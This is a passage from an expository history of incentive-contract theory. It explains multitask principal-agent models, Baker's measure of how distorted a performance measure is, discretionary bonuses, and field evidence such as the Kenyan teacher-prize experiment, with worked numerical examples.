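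Removing the pleasant part of the work, $-(t_1 + t_2)$, from the teacher's cost in the worked example shows how much. A teacher on a fixed wage now does nothing. With any bonus the teacher does only tested work, $t_1 = b$, and the surplus is $b - \tfrac12 b^2$, which is highest at $b = 1$. The tasks compete exactly as before, but the best rate rises from 0.5 to 1 because the teacher does no untested work even without a bonus, so a bonus can't reduce it.

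Kerr had warned that an employer who relies on staff to care about their jobs is only a fortunate bystander. The employer in the 1991 model has to rely on this, so the case for weak incentives depends on employees' willingness to do useful work without a bonus. That assumption is mild for teachers, nurses and many craftsmen, but more doubtful for someone in a dull job with no supervisor. Holmström and Milgrom also assume that the employee, who is indifferent about how to divide the day, will follow the employer's wishes. Ordinary instructions may be enough, but only if the employee has no strong preference of their own.

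The principal has a separate reason to pay no bonus if even the first hour of work is unpleasant. To get any effort, the bonus rate must exceed the marginal cost of that first hour, $C'(0)$, so the agent bears risk that costs at least $\tfrac12 r\,C'(0)^2\sigma^2$, however little work the principal wants. For a minor task, this fixed cost of incentives can exceed the value of the work. This qualifies the earlier finding that no finite amount of risk drives the best rate to zero, which held for an effort cost of $\tfrac12 e^2$, where $C'(0)=0$.

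### Employees and contractors

The second proposition deals with Williamson's observation that firms use low-powered incentives and markets use high-powered ones. An agent divides time between producing output, worth $B(t_1)$, and looking after an asset, such as a machine or the goodwill of customers. The asset's value changes by $V(t_2)$ plus a random amount. Nobody can measure that value well enough to base pay on it, but whoever owns the asset gains or loses when it changes. The agent is an employee if the firm owns the asset and an independent contractor if the agent owns it.

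A commission on output has the same effect as the homeowner's bonus, because the employee puts all their attention into output and neglects the asset. Holmström and Milgrom assume that output and care of the asset both matter enough that it is better to divide the hours the employee will willingly work between them than to get the most out of either one alone. Under that assumption, the best employment contract is a fixed wage.

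A contractor on a fixed fee would neglect output and give all their attention to the asset, because its value belongs to them. The contractor therefore needs a positive rate on output, strong enough to balance the incentive that comes with ownership. The employee should have no incentive for output because they have none to look after the asset.

Which arrangement is better depends on risk. Suppose each activity is worth four times the square root of the time spent on it, and the cost function is the one from the numerical example above. The employee spends one unit of time on each activity, and the surplus is 10. A contractor who keeps the full value of both spends about 1.75 units on each, and the surplus is about 11.5 before any allowance for risk. If output has no noise and only the asset's value is uncertain, with variance $\sigma_v^2$, contracting is better until $r\sigma_v^2$ passes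 about 2.9. Beyond that, the risk the contractor bears outweighs the gain from the extra effort. In general, greater risk aversion, noisier output and a more uncertain asset value all favour employment.

This argument supports Williamson's conclusion without relying on haggling or on equipment or skills that are useless to anyone else. It also offers an answer to the puzzle of franchised and company-owned stores. In fast food, a franchisee paid a royalty of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest. The franchisee gains when the restaurant becomes more valuable, but a company's own manager doesn't, so a large commission would distract the manager, but not the franchisee, from the restaurant's long-term value.

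Holmström and Milgrom also cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on how makers of electronic components sold their products. Some districts had an employed sales force and others had independent representatives. The best predictor of an employed force was the perceived difficulty of measuring what each salesperson had sold. Variables from theories like Williamson's, such as specific training, had no significant effect, except for confidential information. These results support the measurement theory but don't settle the matter. The data show which arrangement firms used, but not whether a different one would have made them worse off. The theory also assumes that no one had measured goodwill, the asset it expects salespeople to neglect. Later researchers tested the theory more directly in schools, clinics and factories.

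### Rules instead of pay

If paying for one task draws effort from another, an employer can also encourage work on a job by restricting the activities that compete with it. Holmström and Milgrom model an employee who has one job for the firm, worth $p$ per hour, and several private activities, such as personal phone calls or selling another company's products. The employer can easily ban an activity entirely but would struggle to limit it to a few minutes.

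An employee who earns $b$ per hour of the firm's work spends time on a private activity until another hour of it is worth only $b$. If the employer bans the activity, all of that time goes to the firm's work. Because the employer must make the job attractive enough to fill, it should allow the activity whenever the time spent on it is worth more to the employee than it would be to the firm.

Take $p = 1$ and let $t$ hours of personal calls be worth $1.5t - \tfrac12 t^2$ to the employee. At $b = 0.8$ the employee spends 0.7 hours on calls worth about 0.81, while the firm would get 0.7 from the same time, so it is better to allow calls. At $b = 0.3$ the employee spends 1.2 hours on calls worth 1.08, while the firm would get 1.2, so a ban is better. The employee values calls the same way in both cases, but spends too much time on them when the incentive is weak. A ban is better whenever $b$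 is below 0.5.

So weak incentives and strict rules go together. A salesperson on commission can choose how to spend the day, while an official on a fixed salary has to keep office hours. As the firm's measure gets noisier, the best commission rate falls and the list of forbidden activities gets longer. The bans only loosely follow the value of the activities. The best policy can ban an activity that is more valuable than a permitted one at every number of hours, because it tempts the employee to spend too long on it.

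In his lecture, Holmström applies this to bureaucracy. On this account, many bureaucratic rules are a reasonable substitute for incentives that would do more harm, even though people detest the rules for discouraging initiative. This explains why some rules should exist, but it is a poor defence of any particular rule, since an organization can easily keep one long after the problem it solved has gone.

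Holmström and Milgrom also predict that pay will depend more on performance for people who work at home, because employers can't remove the distractions there. The spread of salaried home working since 2020 doesn't easily fit this prediction. Perhaps employers have found other ways to check on the work, or perhaps home is less distracting than Holmström and Milgrom assumed.

### Dividing up the tasks

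An employer with more than one worker can also give competing tasks to different people. In their model with two identical workers and many small tasks, Holmström and Milgrom conclude that each task should be one person's responsibility, with the hardest-to-measure tasks going to one worker and the easiest to the other. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks should have weaker incentives and less strenuous work.

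The employer makes one person responsible for each task because anyone whose pay depends on a task's measured result bears the risk that luck will affect that result. If two people share a task, both need their pay to depend on it, so both bear the risk and the employer has to compensate both.

A numerical example shows why it helps to sort tasks by how well they can be measured. Two workers share four tasks that each need one unit of attention. Each worker's effort cost is half the square of their total attention. A worker who handles $T$ tasks therefore needs a rate of $T$ on every one, because the worker would neglect any task that paid less. Three tasks are perfectly measurable and the fourth is noisy, with $\tfrac12 r\sigma^2 = 1$, so its risk costs the square of the rate. If each worker takes two tasks, both need a rate of 2, and the effort costs 4 in total and the risk another 4. If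 one worker takes only the noisy task and the other takes the remaining three, the rates are 1 and 3. The effort now costs 5, because the load is uneven, but the risk costs only 1. The total falls from 8 to 6 even though the workers are identical.

For schools, this suggests having different teachers for tested and untested skills, an idea the economist Derek Neal has promoted based on the model. Holmström adds that teachers who specialize in soft skills should not be responsible for narrow test results. But curiosity may be hard to teach separately, and speed and quality are often aspects of the same action. Holmström and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can regroup tasks. They add that when tasks are large, the benefit of equal workloads may reverse some of the results. They also assume that measurement errors are independent across tasks. If the errors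 are correlated, the best grouping also depends on the correlations.

Christian Laux showed in 2001 that combining tasks may be cheaper than separating them when workers have limited liability, meaning that the employer can withhold a bonus but can't fine anyone. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) sets this result beside the case for separating tasks. Suppose effort on a task costs the worker 1 and raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent. A worker with one such task needs a bonus of 2.5 for success, which costs the employer 2 on average, so two workers cost 4. A single worker with both tasks will work hard on both for a bonus of about 4.17, paid only if both succeed, which costs about 2.67 on average. The two tasks are equally measurable, so the example doesn't contradict the case for separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. But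 it shows that splitting a job can be expensive, and an employer would have to weigh that expense against the distortion that splitting removes.

### Does pay have to be linear?

So far every contract has paid a constant rate per unit of the measure. This looks like a simplification made for convenience, and in the model as first stated it excludes better contracts. James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that when an agent makes a single choice of effort and the noise is normal, the employer can come as close as one likes to the ideal by paying a flat wage unless the result is disastrous, and then punishing the agent severely. Under normal noise, a bad enough result is overwhelming evidence of low effort, so an agent who works hard runs almost no risk of the punishment.

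No one writes contracts like that, and Holmström and Milgrom had given a reason in 1987. Real agents adjust what they do as they see results, rather than choosing once. Near the end of the month, a salesperson with a monthly target will hold sales over to the next month if they are far behind or have already met the target. A constant rate pays the same for the next sale at any point. In the 1987 model, the agent controls the drift of a randomly moving total and can watch the total as it moves. The best contract then pays a linear function of the final total, and the agent works at a constant pace. The proof requires exponential utility, under which changes in the agent's income don't alter their attitude to risk. Holmström and Milgrom think the model fits piece rates and commissions over periods of up to about a year, and admit to stretching it further.

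Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, defends linear pay without those assumptions. The principal knows some but not all of the actions an agent could take, and judges each contract by its worst possible outcome. Suppose the agent receives a third of output, and one known action would give the agent an expected 400 after costs. Any unknown action the agent prefers must also give at least 400. The principal keeps twice what the agent is paid, and so can expect at least 800. Carroll proves that no contract offers a better guarantee than the best linear one. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, extend the result to a principal who picks the contract by lottery. The lottery can improve the guarantee, sometimes greatly, but the principal can still get the best guarantee using only linear contracts. They also list several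 related models in which the contract with the best guarantee is not linear.

These guarantees do not hold for a flawed measure, because Carroll's argument depends on the agent receiving a share of what the principal wants. If a district pays a teacher a third of a test score, the unknown action that earns the teacher 400 might be altering answer sheets, and the district is guaranteed nothing. Linear pay aligns the agent's interests with the measure, so it helps only to the extent that the measure matches the true objective.

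The central result doesn't depend heavily on the contract being linear. In the worked example without noise, any contract that leads the teacher to do 1.33 units of tested work, whether through a rate of 0.5 or a bonus for reaching a target, leaves the same 0.33 units of untested work. This is because the teacher's choice of untested work depends on the amount of tested work, not on how the district pays for it. A better-designed contract could reduce the loss from noise, but it couldn't remove the competition between the tasks.

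### Perfect substitutes and fragile contracts

The assumption that the agent's cost of effort depends only on total hours, not on how they are divided among tasks, is much harder to defend. It rules out tasks that complement each other and workers who find the tenth hour of one task more tiring than the first hour of another. Holmström and Milgrom list this among their caveats. They also report how their second proposition changes under a general quadratic cost, which allows tasks to be imperfect substitutes. An employee's best commission need no longer be zero, but it is always smaller than an independent contractor's.

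When the tasks are perfect substitutes, a fixed wage also works well only if the contractor is indifferent between them. In the remodelling example, a bonus of 0.1 halved the surplus. A contractor who slightly preferred to finish quickly would halve it even without a bonus. When the tasks are imperfect substitutes, behaviour changes gradually. In the teacher example with $\gamma = 0.5$, raising the rate from 0 to 0.1 reduces untested work only from 0.67 to 0.60. The sudden drop in the remodelling example comes from its cost function and would be surprising in most real jobs.

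Other multitask models have a similar weakness for different reasons. In *Multitask principal-agent problems*, Bond and Gomes (2009) study cases such as a manager who oversees several projects, and allow the tasks to be complements or substitutes. They find that the best incentive schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that a small change in the underlying conditions can make the agent's effort collapse, and that effort tends to concentrate on too few tasks. Since an employer never knows the cost function exactly, it would be better to give up a little of the theoretical surplus for a scheme that still works when the estimates are wrong.

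Besides a fixed wage or a bonus tied to a formula, an employer can offer a voluntary bonus, decided after seeing the work. Fehr and Schmidt's *Fairness and Incentives in a Multitask Principal-Agent Model* reports an experiment in which almost all agents on a piece rate ignored the unpaid task, while voluntary bonuses drew high effort on both tasks. Such a bonus requires someone who can judge the whole job, even if no contract could specify it. If nobody can judge it, the employer has only the measure, and has to decide how closely it must track the true objective before giving it much weight.

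## 1992 to 2002: Baker measures distortion and sets pay by it

Holmström and Milgrom showed when an employer should use weak incentives, but their model gives no single figure for how distorted a measure is. George Baker, an economist at Harvard Business School, supplied one. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), he showed that pay tied to something other than the principal's objective generally fails to give ideal incentives, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. This can happen even when the agent has just one task, because the agent knows things the principal doesn't.

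### An agent who can tell when the measure pays

Suppose a unit of a teacher's effort adds $v$ to what the pupils really learn and $m$ to their test score. Both vary from day to day, because some topics matter more than others and some are likelier to come up in the test. The teacher sees $m$ before deciding how hard to work, and the district never sees it. As before, the teacher earns $b$ per unit of score, and effort $e$ costs $\tfrac12 e^2$. A unit of effort brings in $bm$, so the teacher sets $e = bm$. Averaged over all days, the surplus is

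$$S(b) = b\,E[vm] - \tfrac12 b^2 E[m^2], \qquad b^* = \frac{E[vm]}{E[m^2]}$$

If one picks units so that $v$ and $m$ both average 1, this becomes Baker's formula:

$$b^* = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_V\sigma_P + 1}{\sigma_P^2 + 1}$$

Here $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_P$ are the standard deviations of $v$ and $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them.

In this example, a unit of effort adds 2 units of learning on half of all days and nothing on the other half. Effort affects the score in the same way, though not necessarily on the same days. Both effects therefore have a standard deviation of 1. The last row of the table uses a more erratic test, on which effort adds 10 points one day in ten and nothing otherwise. The ideal surplus is what the district would get if it could see $v$ each day and order the right effort.

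| $\sigma_V$ | $\sigma_P$ | $\rho$ | Best $b$ | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 5% |

When $\rho = 1$, effort raises the score on exactly the days when it produces learning, and full-strength pay is ideal. When $\rho = 0$, the teacher still works only on days when effort raises the score, but on half of those days it produces no learning. At $b = 1$, the cost of the effort then equals the value of the learning, as in the drilling example. A more erratic test makes this worse, because it makes the teacher's effort vary more, and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort.

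If the teacher had to choose the day's effort before knowing $m$, effort would be $b$ every day, the best rate would be 1 whatever the correlation, and the surplus would be half the ideal. In the first three rows, knowing $m$ first raises the surplus above that level if $\rho$ is above about 0.41, because the teacher then mostly works on the right days, and lowers it if $\rho$ is smaller.

This sharpens the earlier distinction between noise and distortion. A flu outbreak after the lessons end is noise, but variation the teacher can foresee acts as distortion, so pay should depend less on the measure even if the teacher is indifferent to risk.

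### Correlation in the wrong place

$\rho$ is the correlation between what *effort* does to the measure and what it does to true value. An employer choosing a measure will naturally check how closely it has tracked value in the past, but the measure's total and total value can be highly correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with effort.

Gibbons, who credits the point to a 2000 article by Baker, compares a division's accounting earnings with the firm's stock price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may move closely together. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the stock price also reflects long-run ones, so a manager paid on earnings has reason to neglect the long run even if the two are closely correlated.

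One can also wrongly reject a good measure because it correlates weakly with true value. Suppose effort raises the measure and true value equally, but large random shocks also affect value. The correlation between the totals could be close to zero, but paying a risk-neutral agent on the measure at full strength would still be ideal. The shocks don't appear in Baker's formula because they don't change what the agent does.

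Another weakness of a past correlation is that it dates from before anyone's pay depended on the measure. If a school gives standardized tests but doesn't use the results to motivate teachers, few teachers have reason to drill students, so scores are a good indication of learning. If the school then ties a bonus to scores, teachers begin to drill by different amounts and the scores become less informative. According to Kaarbøe and Olsen's *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (2006), Baker's 2002 article on distortion and risk uses this case to explain why seemingly good measures degrade.

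The same idea can be used to detect distortion that nobody can see directly. *A general test for distortions in performance measures* (2008) examines how the association between a measure and the organization's true goal changes once the organization introduces the measure. Data from a public-sector organization showed a change consistent with distortion. This test is better than a single correlation, but it requires data on the true goal, at least for a while.

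### Gaming and sales commissions

Baker applied the 1992 model to the gaming of performance measures, revenue-based sales commissions, and relative performance evaluation, in which an agent's pay depends on how they compare with others.

In this model, an informed agent responds to a bonus by gaming the measure. Even if effort is equally valuable every day, an agent paid at the best bonus rate works too hard on days when the measure responds very strongly to effort and too little on the rest. Real cases are often cruder. AT&T once paid software engineers by the number of lines in their programs and got unnecessarily long programs. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) takes this example from an earlier survey. At Dun & Bradstreet, salespeople earned no commission unless a customer bought a bigger subscription to the firm's credit reports than the year before. By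 1989 the company faced lawsuits alleging that salespeople had overstated customers' past usage to sell them bigger subscriptions.

Revenue commissions are easier to defend. If every product has a profit margin of 40 percent, effort that raises revenue by 100 dollars raises profit by 40 dollars. A 40 percent commission passes all of that profit to the salesperson, and under the formula it is the best rate no matter how much sales vary between customers.

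Now suppose profit margins differ between customers and the salesperson knows which customers are which. An hour spent with a regular customer brings in 100 dollars of revenue and 40 of profit. An hour with a bargain hunter brings in 300 dollars of revenue but no profit, because the salesperson has to discount heavily. If one customer in ten is a bargain hunter, the best commission falls from 40 percent to 20. If half are, it falls to 4 percent, and a 40 percent commission would be worse than no commission. The firm might do better to limit discounts and keep the commission high, because that would remove the distortion, while a lower commission only weakens the salesperson's response to it.

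### From days to tasks

Baker's 2002 article gives the result a geometric form for an agent with several tasks. Let $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ be the effort on each task. True value is $f\cdot a = f_1a_1 + \dots + f_na_n$, and the measure is $g\cdot a$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. So $f$ lists how much each task matters and $g$ lists how much each task counts. Each effort costs half its square, whatever the agent does on the other tasks. The agent sets $a_i = bg_i$, which gives

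$$S(b) = b\,(f\cdot g) - \tfrac12 b^2 (g\cdot g) - \tfrac12 r\sigma^2b^2, \qquad b^* = \frac{f\cdot g}{g\cdot g + r\sigma^2}$$

The formula predates the article. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, traces it to Gerald Feltham and J. Xie's 1994 article in *The Accounting Review*. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, explains that they built their model by combining Holmström and Milgrom's multitask setting with the standard simplifying assumptions of linear pay, exponential utility and normal noise. Researchers have since used the model to compare measures.

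Baker's addition was to measure distortion by the angle $\theta$ between $f$ and $g$, drawn as two arrows from the same point. Its cosine is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{f\cdot g}{|f|\,|g|}$$

where $|f|$ and $|g|$ are the lengths of the arrows. If they point the same way, the angle is zero and the measure rewards every task in proportion to its value. If they are at right angles, paying on the measure produces nothing useful on balance. Budde shows that with a risk-neutral agent the *square* of the cosine is the share of the ideal surplus that the best linear contract can achieve.

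The 1992 model has the same mathematical structure, though its agent chooses which days to work on rather than which tasks. Each kind of day acts as a separate task, weighted by how often it occurs, so $E[vm]/E[m^2]$ is the same ratio as $f\cdot g/(g\cdot g)$. The percentages in the first table are also squared cosines.

### Leaving something out or rewarding something worthless

The next table applies the formula to an agent with two tasks and no noise.

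| Flaw in the measure | $f$ | $g$ | Best $b$ | Angle | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards a worthless action | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 45° | 50% |
| Rewards it three times as much | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 0.1 | 72° | 10% |
| Omits a valuable task | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 45° | 50% |
| Weights two valuable tasks wrongly | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.4 | 27° | 80% |
| Rewards a harmful action | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 90° | 0% |
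| None, but in different units | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 0.1 | 0° | 100% |

A measure that rewards drilling and a measure that omits curiosity have the same angle and lose the same share of the surplus, but the best pay rate is below the full rate of 1 only for the measure that rewards drilling. When the measure omits curiosity, the best rate stays at 1 however valuable curiosity is, because the teacher puts no effort into it at any $b$, and the district can't recover any of the lost surplus by adjusting the pay.

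This depends on the cost function. Gibbons notes that the function rules out the potentially important case in which tasks compete for effort. When tasks compete, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model, a measure that omits a task can justify weak incentive pay.

Harmful actions give the strongest case for no incentive at all. In the fifth row, each unit of pay produces one unit of benefit and one of damage, so the best rate is zero even though the tasks don't compete and the measure has no noise. If the damage were any greater, the formula would give a negative rate, which in practice means no bonus.

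The last row shows that the size of $b$ alone is not enough to judge distortion. A best rate of 0.1 can mean that the measure is badly distorted or that it is a perfect measure in small units. Gibbons separates the two by writing the noise-free rate as $(|f|/|g|)\cos\theta$. The ratio of lengths adjusts for the units, and only the cosine, which captures alignment, reflects how good the measure is.

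Adding a second measure can work better than weakening pay on the first. Feltham and Xie, who called rewarded but worthless activity "window dressing", studied how to combine measures to reduce both distortion and risk. Suppose that besides the test score the district can exactly count the hours spent on practice papers, a second measure with $g = (0, 1)$. Paying 1 per unit of score and charging 1 per unit of practice cancels the reward for drilling and leaves the reward for teaching at full strength. If both measures are noisy, with $r\sigma^2 = 1$ for each, the best rates are 0.4 on the score and −0.2 on practice. Without the second measure, the best rate on the score would be only 0.33, so even a noisy count of practice hours supports somewhat stronger pay for the score.

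### What noise and distortion cost together

Budde also shows that the losses from distortion and noise multiply:

$$\text{share of ideal surplus} = \cos^2\theta \times \frac{g\cdot g}{g\cdot g + r\sigma^2}$$

This quantifies Gibbons's claim that alignment matters more than noise. Suppose a salesperson's job has two equally valuable parts, phoning customers and listening to what they need. The firm can pay for calls, which it counts exactly but which miss the listening, or for profit, which reflects both parts but depends heavily on luck. Paying for calls yields half the ideal surplus. Paying for profit yields $2/(2 + r\sigma^2)$ of it, which is also half when $r\sigma^2 = 2$ but only a quarter when $r\sigma^2 = 6$. Paying for calls is therefore better when the salesperson is cautious enough, and the market volatile enough, that $r\sigma^2$ exceeds 2.

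Kaarbøe and Olsen list the choice between paying for inputs and paying for outputs among the puzzles that Baker's 2002 article addresses. Another is why employers sometimes put little weight on measures that respond strongly to effort and contain little noise. Under the formula, with $f = (1, 0)$ and $r\sigma^2 = 1$, a measure with $g = (1, 3)$ has ten times the signal-to-noise ratio of one with $g = (1, 0)$, but its best rate is 1/11 instead of 1/2 because all the extra signal comes from the worthless task.

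These rates assume that the firm can lower the salary to recover what it expects to pay in bonuses. Thiele considers a risk-neutral worker whose pay can't be negative in any outcome. The firm then can't recover the bonus, so it maximizes profit by setting the rate at half of $f\cdot g/(g\cdot g)$. For the test that rewards drilling, the rate is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The firm would halve the rate even if the measure were perfect.

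### When the angle misleads

Baker's angle compares what the measure rewards with what the principal values, but the comparison that matters is between the agent's efforts and the ideal efforts. The two comparisons agree only if all tasks are equally hard for the agent and don't affect each other.

Budde's example has one valuable task and one worthless task, and a measure that rewards both equally. Doing either task makes the other easier. The angle is 45 degrees, which suggests that the firm will get half the ideal surplus, but with a risk-neutral agent it gets three quarters. The worthless task helps with the valuable one, so an ideal contract would have the agent do some of it. Budde corrects the index by measuring the angle between the efforts the measure induces and the ideal efforts instead. This works, but the employer now has to know how hard each task is for the agent and how the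 tasks interact.

Schnedler asks which measure an employer should pick from several with the same signal-to-noise ratio. The perfectly aligned measure is best if all tasks are independent and equally burdensome to the agent. Otherwise, with a risk-averse agent, it generally isn't. Suppose arithmetic and curiosity are equally valuable, but a given amount of work on curiosity is ten times as burdensome to the teacher. With moderate risk (noise that would halve the best rate if the tasks were equally burdensome), Schnedler's formula implies that the best measure gives curiosity less than a fifth of the weight it gives arithmetic. Pay has a limited effect when risk is costly, and the employer gets more for it by concentrating on the work that responds most to pay. In extreme cases the best measure can be almost at right angles to the true objective.

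This seriously limits the angle's practical use, since few real jobs consist of equally difficult, unrelated tasks. Perfect alignment is still a sound goal when the agent is indifferent to risk, because such an agent always chooses the ideal efforts when paid at the right rate on a perfectly aligned measure. A better index would change the numbers in the tables but not the reason for weak incentives, which is that some of the effort that pay based on the measure induces isn't worth its cost.

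### Bonuses that rely on judgment

A supervisor can often see that an employee has gamed a measure even if no contract could define gaming in advance. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (working paper 1993, journal article 1994), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy analysed how a firm can use the supervisor's judgment to offset distortion.

In their model, a unit of effort is always worth the same to the firm, but its effect on the objective measure, $m$, varies and only the worker sees it in advance. A bonus $b$ on the measure alone should be $1/(1 + \mathrm{Var}(m))$, which is Baker's 1992 formula with $\sigma_V = 0$. The firm can add a bonus $B$ that it pays when it judges that the worker has really contributed. This second bonus encourages steady effort whether or not the measure happens to be responsive, and the best formula bonus shrinks to

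$$b = \frac{1 - B}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(m)}$$

At $B = 1$ the firm has no use for the measure. But a court can't enforce a bonus based on judgment, so a firm could accept good work and then declare it poor. Workers will trust the promise of a bonus only if the firm would lose more in future cooperation by breaking it than it would save today, which limits how big $B$ can be.

Baker and colleagues' formulas give the following bonuses for one of their numerical cases, in which the firm discounts the future at 8 percent a period.

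| Distortion, $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ | Formula bonus if used alone | Formula bonus in combination | Subjective bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

The worse the measure, the more the firm relies on judgment. But a fairly good measure can make a subjective bonus unworkable. The firm could break its promise to pay the bonus and carry on with formula pay at little loss, so its workers have no reason to trust the promise. A somewhat distorted measure can therefore do harm beyond its direct effect on incentives, because it also rules out the bonus that would correct the distortion.

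When the measure is so bad that formula pay alone would lose money, the relationship reverses. A firm that breaks its promise can no longer fall back on formula pay, and a small formula bonus makes the job more profitable and the promise easier to believe. If the discount rate in the example rises to 9 percent, neither kind of bonus can survive alone when the distortion has a variance between about 3.2 and 10.3, but the two can survive together.

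A firm can also apply judgment to the measure itself. If it learns afterwards how responsive the measure was, $m$, it can pay less per unit on days when the score was easy to raise and more when it was hard. A total rate of $1/m$ removes the distortion. The firm is most tempted to break its promise when $m$ is low, because it then owes the largest discretionary payment. Baker and colleagues find that it may do best to guarantee a higher fixed rate than the ideal scheme would, accepting some excess effort on easy days so that workers can believe it will pay the rest. Such a contract specifies how the firm measures performance but deliberately leaves vague how the firm will reward it.

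Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, fits the model well. Its workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and half from a year-end bonus that depended on supervisors' ratings of dependability, quality, output, ideas and cooperation. Total pay was about twice the manufacturing average, and productivity was more than twice the industry's. Piece rates made the workforce valuable, which gave the company a reason to keep paying the discretionary bonus. Baker and colleagues offer this and other cases as illustrations. These cases don't show that the subjective bonus caused the productivity, since a company that has kept its promises for decades may differ from others in many ways.

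The model leaves out rewards that no contract mentions. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that a teacher with no bonus may still teach to the test, because good scores suggest talent and can lead to a higher salary or a better class later. Setting $b$ to zero therefore doesn't remove the incentive to raise scores. Cutting formula pay whenever a measure gets worse can also be a mistake. If an employee hoping for promotion already puts effort into work that looks impressive but has little value, the employer may need a strong bonus on something else, even a distorted measure, to redirect that effort.

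## 1999 to 2026: tests of the theory in schools, clinics and factories

The case for weak incentives on a flawed measure assumes that people paid on the measure move effort towards it and away from other work, that this shift harms something the employer values, and that a weaker incentive would do better. The first claim can be true without the second, and both can be true without the third, since a weaker incentive also gets the employer less of the measured work. Economists have often tested whether effort shifts, but rarely whether weak incentives are best.

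Prendergast's 1999 survey, *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, found plenty of evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less that firms design contracts as the theory predicts. Economists had made little progress in telling plausible theories apart. They also still knew little about how firms motivate workers whose output is hard to measure, the workers multitask theory is mainly about.

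### Do riskier jobs have weaker incentives?

The one-task model predicts that pay will depend less on results where results depend more on luck. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected the tests of this prediction. Of eleven studies of executives and share options, three found the predicted negative relationship, three found a positive one and five found nothing significant. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for part of the crop, found that the farmer kept a larger share where returns were riskier. Three of five franchising studies found that franchising was more common in riskier settings, and the other two found no relationship. One of those two was Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronics sales, which had supported Holmström and Milgrom on the difficulty of measuring performance.

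Prendergast's explanation is that firms delegate more when they know less about what a worker should do. A construction company that knows Canada well can tell its Canadian project manager what to do, check that the manager does it, and pay a salary. In Armenia it doesn't know what the manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to the project's profit.

In a small model of this effect, a manager can work on either of two activities, whose returns are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the manager knows which return is higher, and the manager may slightly prefer the less profitable activity. If headquarters lets the manager choose and pays for output, it can expect a return $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$, higher than if it picked an activity blindly. Output pay is worthwhile once this gain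 exceeds the extra cost of measuring output instead of effort, plus a small allowance for the manager's preference. With three activities the gain is about $0.85\sigma$, so more complicated jobs can justify more performance pay, provided a good overall measure exists.

That condition makes distortion relevant again. If the manager can doctor the accounts more easily in Armenia than in Canada, profit is a worse measure where the company most needs a good one, and the salary may be better there after all. Prendergast therefore expects riskier jobs to have stronger incentives only where output is easy to measure well, as with a harvest or a franchise.

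All these studies compare contracts that firms and workers had already chosen, so they can't show how a different contract would have worked. They also concern noise, so their mixed results weaken the argument that firms use weak incentives to protect employees from risk, but not the argument from distortion. Testing the distortion argument requires changing the pay and then examining work the pay doesn't cover.

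### Prizes for exam results in Kenya

In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools in western Kenya, picked at random from a list of 100. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared these schools with the other 50. The prizes went to teachers at the schools whose pupils did best, or improved most, in the district exams. They ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a teacher's monthly salary. To discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away, the scoring formula gave a very low mark to any pupil who missed the exam.

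By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula. An increase of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile. About two-thirds of the gain came from persuading more enrolled pupils to sit the exam. Marks on the exam itself rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, which was significant only at the 10 percent level. On a separate, mostly fill-in-the-blank exam that carried no prizes, the effect was close to zero. The prizes had no effect on how many pupils dropped out, and the gain on the formula was gone the year after the prizes ended.

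Teachers' behaviour helps explain these results. Head teachers in the prize schools reported more exam-preparation sessions, where pupils learned, for example, never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. But teachers were still absent about one day in five and set no more homework than teachers elsewhere. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils' reports did not confirm this.

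So the extra effort went mainly into what the formula rewarded. Teachers may not have taken that effort away from anything else, since Glewwe and colleagues found no fall in attendance, homework or marks on the unrewarded exam. This fits Baker's model, in which drilling wastes effort but does not displace teaching, better than Holmström and Milgrom's. However, the difference between the effects on the two exams is not statistically significant, and the prizes may have produced moderate gains in learning that the study was too small to detect.

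Non-experimental research in the United States, which Glewwe and colleagues review, often found similarly narrow gains. A Kentucky scheme raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the rewarded test, but by much less on another test. School districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on the days of important tests.

### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

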